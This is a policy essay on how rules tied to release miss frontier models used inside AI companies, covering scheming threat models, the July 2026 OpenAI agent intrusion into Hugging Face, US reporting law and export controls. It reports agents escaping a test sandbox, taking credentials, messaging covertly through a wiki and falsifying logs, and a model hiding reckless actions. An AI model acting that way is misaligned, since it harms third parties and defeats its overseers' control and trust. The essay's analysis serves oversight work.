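# Internal deployment of automated AI researchers as a gap in international oversight

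## What internal deployment is and why rules tied to release can miss it

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the organisation that developed it, rather than its release to customers or the public. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), use new models internally before anyone outside can, and some models are never released. Staff use these models for writing software, office work and, increasingly, automated AI research, in which AI systems design experiments, write training code and analyse results. Much AI law is structured like product law, with duties that begin when a company sells a model, offers it to the public or sends it abroad. A model used only in-house may never trigger those duties. This matters to other countries because a stolen model, or an AI agent operating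 on the internet outside its developer's control, can do damage anywhere.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, defines internal deployment as a developer making a system available only to its own organisation. Release means making a model available to anyone outside the developer, even a few selected customers. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who holds the weights can run the model. Internal deployment differs from testing because the company is running the model to get other work done rather than to learn about the model.

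These stages overlap in practice. Suppose a company is four months into training a model and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, every few days. An engineer tests whether the latest checkpoint can find a fault in some data-processing code. It can, and colleagues start using it to find faults in their own code. Three weeks later the team leaves it running overnight with permission to edit the code, and no one wants to go back to the old model. Training has not stopped, and no manager has approved a launch. The first trial was a test and the overnight runs are internal deployment, but the change did not happen on any particular day. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) makes the general point that a model can go from experiment to reliance without any moment that clearly counts as deployment. A law that applies only after such a moment may not cover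 the model until long after the company has come to rely on it.

### How internal systems differ from public ones

Developers train public chatbots to refuse harmful requests, filter their inputs and outputs, and limit what customers may do with them. Some of these protections get in the way inside the company. Kwon and Casper note that developers often use "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request. In April 2025, companies disclosed so little that Stix and colleagues mostly had to infer that internal safeguards were likely to be weaker.

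Events in 2026 supplied some evidence. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), a Fortune report, describes tests in which Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies while running without the monitoring and filters that Anthropic puts on public versions. OpenAI said it had deliberately left safeguards off in the test from which its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because these were tests, they fall just outside internal deployment as defined here, but they show what a frontier model can do from inside its developer's own systems without the usual protections. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that missing safeguards were "potentially a factor" in some recent incidents, though he did not tie the remark to a specific case.

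Employees can also have more access to a model than customers do. Customers use it through a metered and logged interface with narrow permissions. An employee may be able to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every request, and Stix and colleagues point out that such an employee could tell the model to serve the employee's own interests. The internal model may also have permissions that no customer's copy has: to read and change the company's private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (April 2026) reports that the company found the model so reliable in early use that it came to use the model broadly, often with wider permissions and less human contact than it had allowed earlier models. In rare cases the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and earlier versions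 of it sometimes seemed to hide that they had done so.

So people trusted the system more as they used it, and gave it more permissions as their trust grew. A review at the start of internal use would not have covered the permissions added later.

### The research loop

AI research has wider consequences than any other work a company can give an unreleased model. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher. The term generally means a system that does research with little human direction, though OpenAI says its version would work under human supervision.

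Stix and colleagues describe the process as a loop. A company trains a model and gives it to its own researchers. The model takes over part of their work. It prepares training data, writes code for the next training run, suggests design changes and runs the experiments that test them. The result is a more capable model, which replaces the older one, does a larger share of the work and helps produce a third.

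Progress may speed up with each cycle, because the models that do the company's research improve along with its product. People may understand less of that research, because they read a shrinking share of the code and choose a shrinking share of the experiments. A fault in one model can also pass to its successors. Apollo is particularly worried about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A scheming model that writes the training data or the safety tests for its successor is well placed to pass those goals on, and the people who would have to notice rely on its work.

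The loop's current strength is less clear. OpenAI cautions that research has many bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep pace with the rise in code and experiments. It also says that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy. The loop is much more controlled with people making these decisions than it would be if they stopped.

The loop does not require release, whether it is weak or strong, so a company can go through it many times without releasing a model. Suppose, with invented figures, that each generation takes six months to build and that the company keeps each model internal for six months before releasing it. When the public gets one model, its successor is starting work inside the company. If automated research then cuts the building time to two months while preparation for release still takes six, a regulator who examines models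 at release would be examining one three generations older than the model doing the research.

### How long models stay inside

AI companies have long used models internally before releasing them, though the record is patchy. Stix and colleagues report that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had been available inside the company for six months. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-4*, mentions six months of work on making the model safer and more accurate. It separately mentions that staff had been using the model for support, sales, content moderation and programming, but doesn't give a duration. "About six months" is therefore a fair reading of the evidence, but not a confirmed figure. The Apollo report's other examples include OpenAI's speech generator Voice Engine, finished in late 2022 and made public in early 2024, and a test-writing model that Meta used only on its own platforms.

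By 2026 companies spoke openly of the advantage. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, calling the model Astra probably the company's "biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He said it had let the team bring some plans forward by six months. This is one manager's social media post, and it flatters the product, but it describes the incentive clearly.

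Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November 2026 that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills described debates among staff over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment and whether to train new ones at all. The sources are anonymous, and the debates may not lead to either change. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

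### The argument in premises

The case for seeing a gap in international oversight has five steps.

1. Frontier developers use their most capable systems internally first.
2. Some serious risks arise during that use.
3. Many rules begin to apply only at release.
4. Those rules therefore act late, or never act if the model stays inside.
5. The harm can cross borders, so other countries have a stake in what happens inside the company.

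It is almost trivially true that developers use their best systems first, since whoever trains a model has it before anyone else. How much this matters depends on how long the delay before release lasts and what kind of work the model does in the meantime.

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by METR in January 2025, is an early and clear defence of the claim that risks arise inside AI companies. METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and it included its own past work among the efforts that had focused on testing before release. Such testing suits cars, toys and medicines, where the main danger is to the person who uses the product. A powerful AI system can also endanger people who never use it, and METR describes three ways this can happen. Thieves can steal the model's weights and put it to harmful use. Employees can misuse it in secret. The model itself,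 working as an agent on the company's systems, can pursue goals that nobody gave it by sabotaging research, copying its weights out of the company, or winning people over to its side. Testing just before release does little to prevent theft, and it comes too late to prevent secret misuse or harmful actions by the model during internal use.

A company that stops using a model ends the risks of use, but someone can still steal the weights. By that reasoning, the danger starts with training, before any deployment, so even a rule triggered by internal use would miss part of it. METR compares this to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which governments require strong security long before anyone uses them.

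METR was forecasting when it wrote this, and the break-ins of 2026 bear out much of what it said about agents. METR asked developers, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a new 24-hour behaviour review before using it more widely inside the company. But according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviours emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Testing earlier helps, but in this case Anthropic found those behaviours through monitoring.

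Kwon and Casper compared EU rules, state laws in California and New York, and a US federal bill, and found that each left ways for internal use to escape oversight. The starkest case is the federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which two US senators introduced in September 2025. It defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody. The bill would require developers to hand over code and weights on request, but its ban on deploying without compliance would not cover a model that stays in the developer's custody. The industry's own proposals also emphasized release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says that the company has long advocated risk assessments for "commercially released models". The essay also proposes limits on the use of AI to improve AI.

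Oversight comes late partly because the rules apply only at release, and partly because internal use is hard to see from outside. When a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and rivals take it apart. Internal use produces no such signals. Kwon and Casper describe the circular problem that results. A regulator must know that a company has a covered system before it can demand information about the system, but it has no power to demand the information that would tell it so. Powers to request information can therefore go unused for years because no one knows what to request.

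The premise that harms can cross borders has less direct evidence, though the mechanisms are simple. Stolen weights run equally well in any country. An agent that reaches another company's servers over the internet can reach servers abroad the same way. And when a model helps build its successor, any faults it passes on will reach customers around the world once the company sells that successor.

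A stronger claim is that no country can manage the problem alone. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, that the American lead over China is far shorter than that, and that international coordination is therefore likely necessary. This argument depends on how long the safety work takes, because one country might be able to complete a year or two of work within its lead. The premise that a country can have a stake in its neighbour's laboratory holds either way, since it doesn't require a treaty to be the only remedy.

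### Objections and replies

Revenue is the most obvious reason to doubt that models will stay hidden. Training is expensive, and customers pay for the best model they can get. The Axios report supports this, since employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which is a fear of too much release. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects companies to have less reason to release models as automated research speeds up. Release takes work that the research loop does not need, such as building filters and interfaces, clearing legal questions, and training the model to make slides and animations. It might also provoke a public or political reaction if each new model threatens another group of jobs. And reaching far more capable AI first could be worth much more than what a company earns from selling today's models.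 This is a forecast by a podcaster and essayist, and a company short of cash may decide differently. The need for revenue makes it less likely that rules tied to release will never apply, but even a company under heavy pressure to sell can use a model internally for six months before releasing it.

Some rules do cover the whole life of a model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to assess serious risks throughout that life, including before a model reaches the market, and the California and New York laws explicitly mention internal use. But Kwon and Casper observe that under these rules the company largely decides which changes to a model are big enough to report. A system that changes a little every day may never undergo a single change big enough to report, even if its changes over a quarter add up to a large one.

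The objection with the most force, to my mind the one any drafter has to answer, concerns the cost to research. *(see below)*

Researchers find faults in a half-finished model by trying it out, so a rule that treats each trial as a deployment would burden safety research as well as other work.

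## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI models under internal test

The best-documented harm from an unreleased model so far resulted from a company's internal test. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing, chiefly a research model that existed only inside the company, left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test, a hacking exercise. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts.

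Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of about the same size. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and a small number of staff used it for internal research. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product. It was evidently on the market by 21 July, because OpenAI's statement of that date called only the research model "pre-release" (OpenAI, 2026). For the test, OpenAI had reduced the safeguards it used for customers. A week after the statement, OpenAI corrected its description of the research model, calling it a prototype that it had never intended to release, and this correction is relevant to which laws applied.

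### Who knew what, and when

Some people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks before the intrusion. Around 26 May, according to the technical report, an internal team noticed an agent messaging other agents through a shared software service, and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked the shared service offline, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders shut the service down, revoked the agents' credentials and told the vendor about the flaw the next day. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

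In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the agents had built a message board, or see why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes them more bluntly as warnings that the company missed and failed to act on. A law whose deadline runs from when "the developer" discovers an incident has to settle whose knowledge counts as the developer's.

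Hugging Face was the first to disclose the intrusion publicly, on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion but not whose system it was. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's account of its investigation. Its analysts first tried commercial frontier models, but the models' safety filters blocked the attack data because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The attacking models had no such filters. The analysts then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights that they could run themselves.

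On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later another alert led OpenAI staff to a cache of files, in which they found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them in response to the breach, and its investigation had turned up one of OpenAI's hostnames. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was responsible. It disclosed this publicly the next day.

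In its July statement, OpenAI credits its own security team with discovering the activity. The team found agent activity on 19 July, but the technical report treats it as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI might well have found the stolen credentials and made the connection even without any public disclosure. But it recognised its own models' involvement only a week after the intrusion ended, by which time Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, stopped it and published an account of it.

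OpenAI stopped the hacking tests on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of research models involved. The company then found another checkpoint from the family still in use and shut it down on 29 July. If OpenAI needed nine days to find every copy in use, a foreign inspector would probably need longer.

Most of this chronology comes from OpenAI, which published it alongside a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. OpenAI limited what the two groups could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period they could examine as 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, gives it as 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes May. The groups also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had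 worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did but much weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew.

### What OpenAI had to report in the United States

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

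Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had come close to the same answer in July, with more doubt. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm, and nobody had suffered an injury. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, and the intrusion might meet some of its conditions:

- **Deception.** In July nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood later found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, which makes the case for deception a good deal stronger.
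- **The exception for tests.** KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the law as excluding this kind of evaluation altogether. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly. It covers evaluations designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour, and this one measured hacking skill.
- **Catastrophic risk.** The incident must also demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to meet, since the financial loss was limited and the link to some future mass-casualty event is remote.

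Snow gave the office's view two weeks before METR and Redwood published. The office has since told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, so the same doubts would arise there. Arnold and Llerena object that a regulator often needs the report to judge whether the company had to file one. This is a version of the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe.

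Even a broader reporting duty would have helped Hugging Face only if the fifteen-day reporting period had started early. If the alert of 27 June had been reportable, the report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the intrusion. If the period had started on 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, the report would have been due on 4 August, long after the public knew.

Snow's answer leaves open whether OpenAI voluntarily sent the state a report. The public might not see such a report, because the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports from California's public records law. OpenAI has since asked for a stricter law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

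The main federal measure was a presidential order signed in June. It asks companies to share models with the government for evaluation before a wider release, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026). That request would not apply to a prototype that was never going to be released.

### What foreign governments learned

European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before these became public, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If "public" means OpenAI's own announcement, OpenAI can have given notice only a day or so earlier, because it did not connect the intrusion to its models until 20 July. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office, the Commission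 body that enforces the EU's AI Act. The report's contents are not public.

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI owed the Commission that report. The Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this incident was reportable, but that future ones may not be. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it probably falls outside the reporting rules, because the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points to a related gap, because the duty applies only once a model is on the market, and the model chiefly responsible was never put on the market.

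GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part in the intrusion than the research prototype, but it may have mattered more legally because it gave the Commission a product on the market that a reporting duty could cover. If the prototype had acted alone, the case for requiring a report would have been weaker, though the harm might have been much the same.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, almost three weeks after the intrusion. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), which cites the Euronews report, the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and had sent formal requests for information. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that requests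 had been sent but did not name the recipients. The requests covered, among other subjects, whether models run in environments that they cannot break out of, which concerns practices inside the laboratory. It is disputed whether the Office can compel an answer about a model that was only under test.

It is less clear whether other foreign governments were notified. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED, which does not name them. The European channel existed because OpenAI sells its models in Europe. A government that has no comparable law, or in whose market the developer sells nothing, would have to rely on the developer to volunteer the news or on another government to pass it along. Arnold and Llerena recommend that the United States and its close allies share such information, and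 they note that some American state laws restrict what a state may pass on about the internal use of models.

### Law enforcement

Laws against breaking into computers apply whether or not the software involved has been released. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. The FBI declined to comment, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026), and no criminal case has become public.

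Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done the same thing, it would probably be a crime under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and would eventually lead to an indictment or sanctions. OpenAI told its models to hack within the test, but says their actions outside it were unintended. Laws written for human intruders are poorly suited to cases where a model breaks into a system without its developer intending it.

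State prosecutors have gone further. California's attorney general announced an investigation, Alabama's office sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August, and other attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. Their investigative powers can produce records that the company would not volunteer, but prosecutors normally use them only after they know that something has gone wrong.

### How far the case reaches

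The agents were taking a test, not doing AI research for OpenAI, and the incident does not show what an automated AI researcher would do or how much one would speed up progress. OpenAI says the protections on its commercial systems, which it had left off for the test, would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. On that view, the intrusion was an accident during an unusually dangerous test, and the remedy is a better-sealed test environment.

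The technical report traces the behaviour back to ordinary training runs, so the hacking test does not fully explain it. On 8 May, an agent working on a spreadsheet exercise needed files from the internet, which it could not reach, and tried to break through the barrier. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for using such workarounds. An agent that learns this habit on spreadsheets could take it into research work, where it would have wider permissions. This is an inference from a few training episodes, but the risk does not depend on a hacking test.

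This is arguably not purely a case about unreleased models, because GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. But OpenAI attributes the main chain of events to the research prototype, and a pre-release inspection of GPT-5.6 Sol would have examined a safer version than the one in the test.

Disclosure also depended on an unusually capable victim. Hugging Face has a security team and its own AI tools, and it noticed the intrusion within days. Other OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring, making roughly 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another, and outside researchers eventually revealed the activity. OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September, weeks after its leadership had learned of it. Euractiv reported that the company had not notified the EU about the wiki, but according to The Next Web, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that a report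 had arrived and would not say when OpenAI had sent it.

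## US export controls and checks before release

OpenAI never intended to release the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, so US checks tied to release did not cover it. Export law looks more promising because it applies whenever something sensitive leaves the country or reaches a foreigner, whether or not it has been released. In June 2026 the US government used it to make Anthropic withdraw two of its most capable models in a single evening.

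### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. A company needs a licence to send a controlled item to certain countries or buyers. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026), if a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the regulations also treat this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident (green card holder), such as a Canadian engineer in San Francisco on a work visa.

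Chips are the simplest case because customs officers can physically stop them. BIS has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the terms several times. It also sends private "is informed" letters, which tell a named exporter that it now needs a licence for certain dealings. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes these letters as a fairly regular tool against sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A laboratory that cannot get chips has less computing power for all its work, including research with models it never releases. Chip controls therefore limit internal deployment abroad, but they don't limit what an American company does with chips it buys at home.

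Model weights are a computer file, and export law can treat them as technology. The Harvard essay quotes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who calls them "the actual technology item itself". On that view, copying weights to a server abroad is an export, and letting a foreign employee handle them in California is probably a deemed export.

Remote access is harder to classify. When a user in Paris sends a prompt to a model on a server in Virginia, the weights never move. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS took the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS does not already have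 that power.

If an American company runs an unreleased model in its own American data centre and only American staff use it, there is no export of any kind, because nothing crosses a border and no foreign person receives anything. Nor is this an "in-country transfer" under the regulations, since that term means a change of user or purpose within a foreign country.

### Two rules that did not depend on release

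BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It was the first general US control on model weights, and it also capped the number of advanced chips that many countries could buy. The weight controls covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a scale that few if any models had then reached. They exempted models whose developers had published the weights.

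This rule covered unreleased models as well as those the public could use through a chatbot. Copying an internal model's weights to a data centre abroad would have required a licence, with exceptions for companies from the United States and close allies. The rule would not have restricted what research a developer did with weights it kept in the United States.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, BIS announced that it was withdrawing the rule because it "stifled American innovation". Lawyers describe the rule's current status differently. The Harvard essay calls it rescinded, while Mayer Brown refers to a policy of not enforcing it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, likewise treats the category for weights as still existing but unenforced. In practice, no general licence requirement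 for weights is in operation.

A reporting rule that BIS proposed in September 2024 came closer to covering internal use. It would have required a developer to report every quarter if it was training a model above the same 10^26 threshold, or planned to within six months. The reports would have covered the training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. Because training triggered the requirement, the government would have learned of a model before anyone inside or outside the company could use it. That would have eased the circular problem Kwon and Casper describe, in which a regulator cannot ask about a system it does not know exists.

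The proposal would not have limited what a developer did with its model, and the reports would have gone only to the US government. On his first day in office, President Trump revoked the Biden executive order on which the proposal was based (Mondaq, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, 2026). BIS had not yet finalised the rule, and it never took effect.

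### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Just over sixteen months later the same administration created a check of its own. Anthropic had announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model could find serious software flaws on a large scale, and officials wanted to see such models early. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, tells agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners.

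All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. A draft from May had allowed the government up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026).

Because the order mentions models "under development", a developer could approach the government long before release. But the only period in the order is counted back from a planned release, so it sets no date for a company that has no plan to release its model. If a company does plan a release but first uses the model internally for six months, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-4, a 30-day review would begin after five months of use. The classified test also measures only hacking ability, so a model that is very good at AI research would be covered only if it were also good enough at hacking. This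 is likely in practice, since both depend on skill with code.

The White House completed the detailed framework in early August and did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reports that during the 30-day review, "employees would be limited from accessing models", with secure storage and detailed logs of who used them. These are more likely government employees than the developer's, though nobody outside the process can be sure without the text. The order makes protection against insiders a condition of the government's access, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) describes the security requirements as applying when the government gets a model. If the developer's employees are meant, the framework contains a short, voluntary federal limit on internal deployment.

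### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use, on 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had given the government the date several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Two days after the release, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave officials a report on how it had got around the model's safeguards. Officials then tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. An official told Axios that when this failed, the Commerce Department turned to export law (*Scoop*, 12 June 2026).

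Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Friday, a tool Commerce had used for chips. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any country or giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

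Anthropic could not separate foreign customers from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company objected that the technique had found only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process with clear technical grounds.

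The Commerce Department lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and users abroad regained access on 1 July.

One important weakness in the legal basis was that Commerce treated an answer to a prompt as a release of the model, although the user never sees the weights or the code. According to the Harvard essay, BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could reply that foreign companies can train a copy of a model on answers collected in bulk, a practice called distillation,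 which Anthropic itself has complained about. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick attributed the withdrawal a week later to a new assessment of diversion risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). That explanation leaves Commerce free to use the same legal theory again.

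### Who could still use the models inside Anthropic

The letter required a licence for foreign persons, so it did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using either model. The weights were still on Anthropic's servers after the public lost access, but the company has not made clear whether these employees kept using the models. In its statement, Anthropic wrote of disabling them for "all our customers" and also of removing access "for all users", and it did not mention internal use by Americans. It could have identified the foreign persons among its staff far more easily than among its customers, because US employers have to check each employee's right to work.

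The letter amounted to a ban for foreign staff unless Commerce granted a licence. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, reports that many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals. They lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks and to Fable 5 for about two and a half. The legal case against Commerce is also weakest for foreign staff, because an engineer who works directly with the weights has the technology itself, while an outside customer sees only answers. The Harvard essay distinguishes such employees from ordinary users for this reason.

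This is the only point at which export law applies inside an American AI company, and it restricts people by nationality, regardless of how they use the model. Under the June letter, a French engineer needed a licence to use Mythos 5 even to format a spreadsheet, while an American could have left it running for a week to design its successor's training without one. The ban could also have slowed safety work, because foreign researchers studying the model's faults would have lost access along with those making it more capable.

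The letter also named two models, so on its face it did not cover a successor still in training, even one that Mythos 5 was helping to build. Mayer Brown's lawyers think the letter could be read broadly, to mean that foreign employees who develop or maintain AI infrastructure could need licences generally, or more narrowly, to mean that Commerce was concerned only with what these two models could do for hackers. Even on the broad reading, Commerce has no authority over research by Americans in the United States.

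Automation would weaken the control further, because the control restricts which people may use a model, and people would do less of the work. Suppose a company replaces twenty foreign engineers with AI agents supervised by two Americans. The agents may do more research than the engineers did, but they are not foreign persons, so the company makes fewer deemed exports.

Export controls therefore restrict some internal research. Chip controls reduce how much of it foreign laboratories can do, a control on weights can stop an American company from moving the work abroad, and the deemed-export rule can remove part of the workforce. None of these applies when Americans use a model in an American data centre, and the companies with the most capable models are American.

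### GPT-5.6 and "de facto" licensing

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still restricted. At the government's request, it first released a preview on 26 June to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that this approach was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted".

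Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare. He had made the argument at length in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The executive order disclaims any licence, but ten days after Trump signed it, the government forced a company to withdraw two products. Developers now know that refusing a government request may lead to similar action.

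This account of the pressure on companies is persuasive, but the threat may not explain everything OpenAI did. Axios' source said OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models.

The government used this system to decide who outside the company could have a model. While officials were deciding which customers should get GPT-5.6, OpenAI was running the internal hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. The intrusion began three days after the reported clearance.

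The government could put the same pressure on companies over internal use. A company that limits a release on request might also agree to limit how it uses an unreleased model in its research. But officials would first have to know about the model, and the 2024 proposal that would have given them that information is no longer being pursued.

### What allies can learn

Foreign governments can see the effects of the American arrangements much better than the rules. "Is informed" letters are private, and the one to Anthropic became public because Bloomberg obtained and published it. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS told a House committee in July that no review across government departments preceded the letter and that none was required. Allies therefore had no wider process to consult or follow. Users in allied countries lost access without warning, according to the University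 of Surrey's announcement of a policy paper on the episode.

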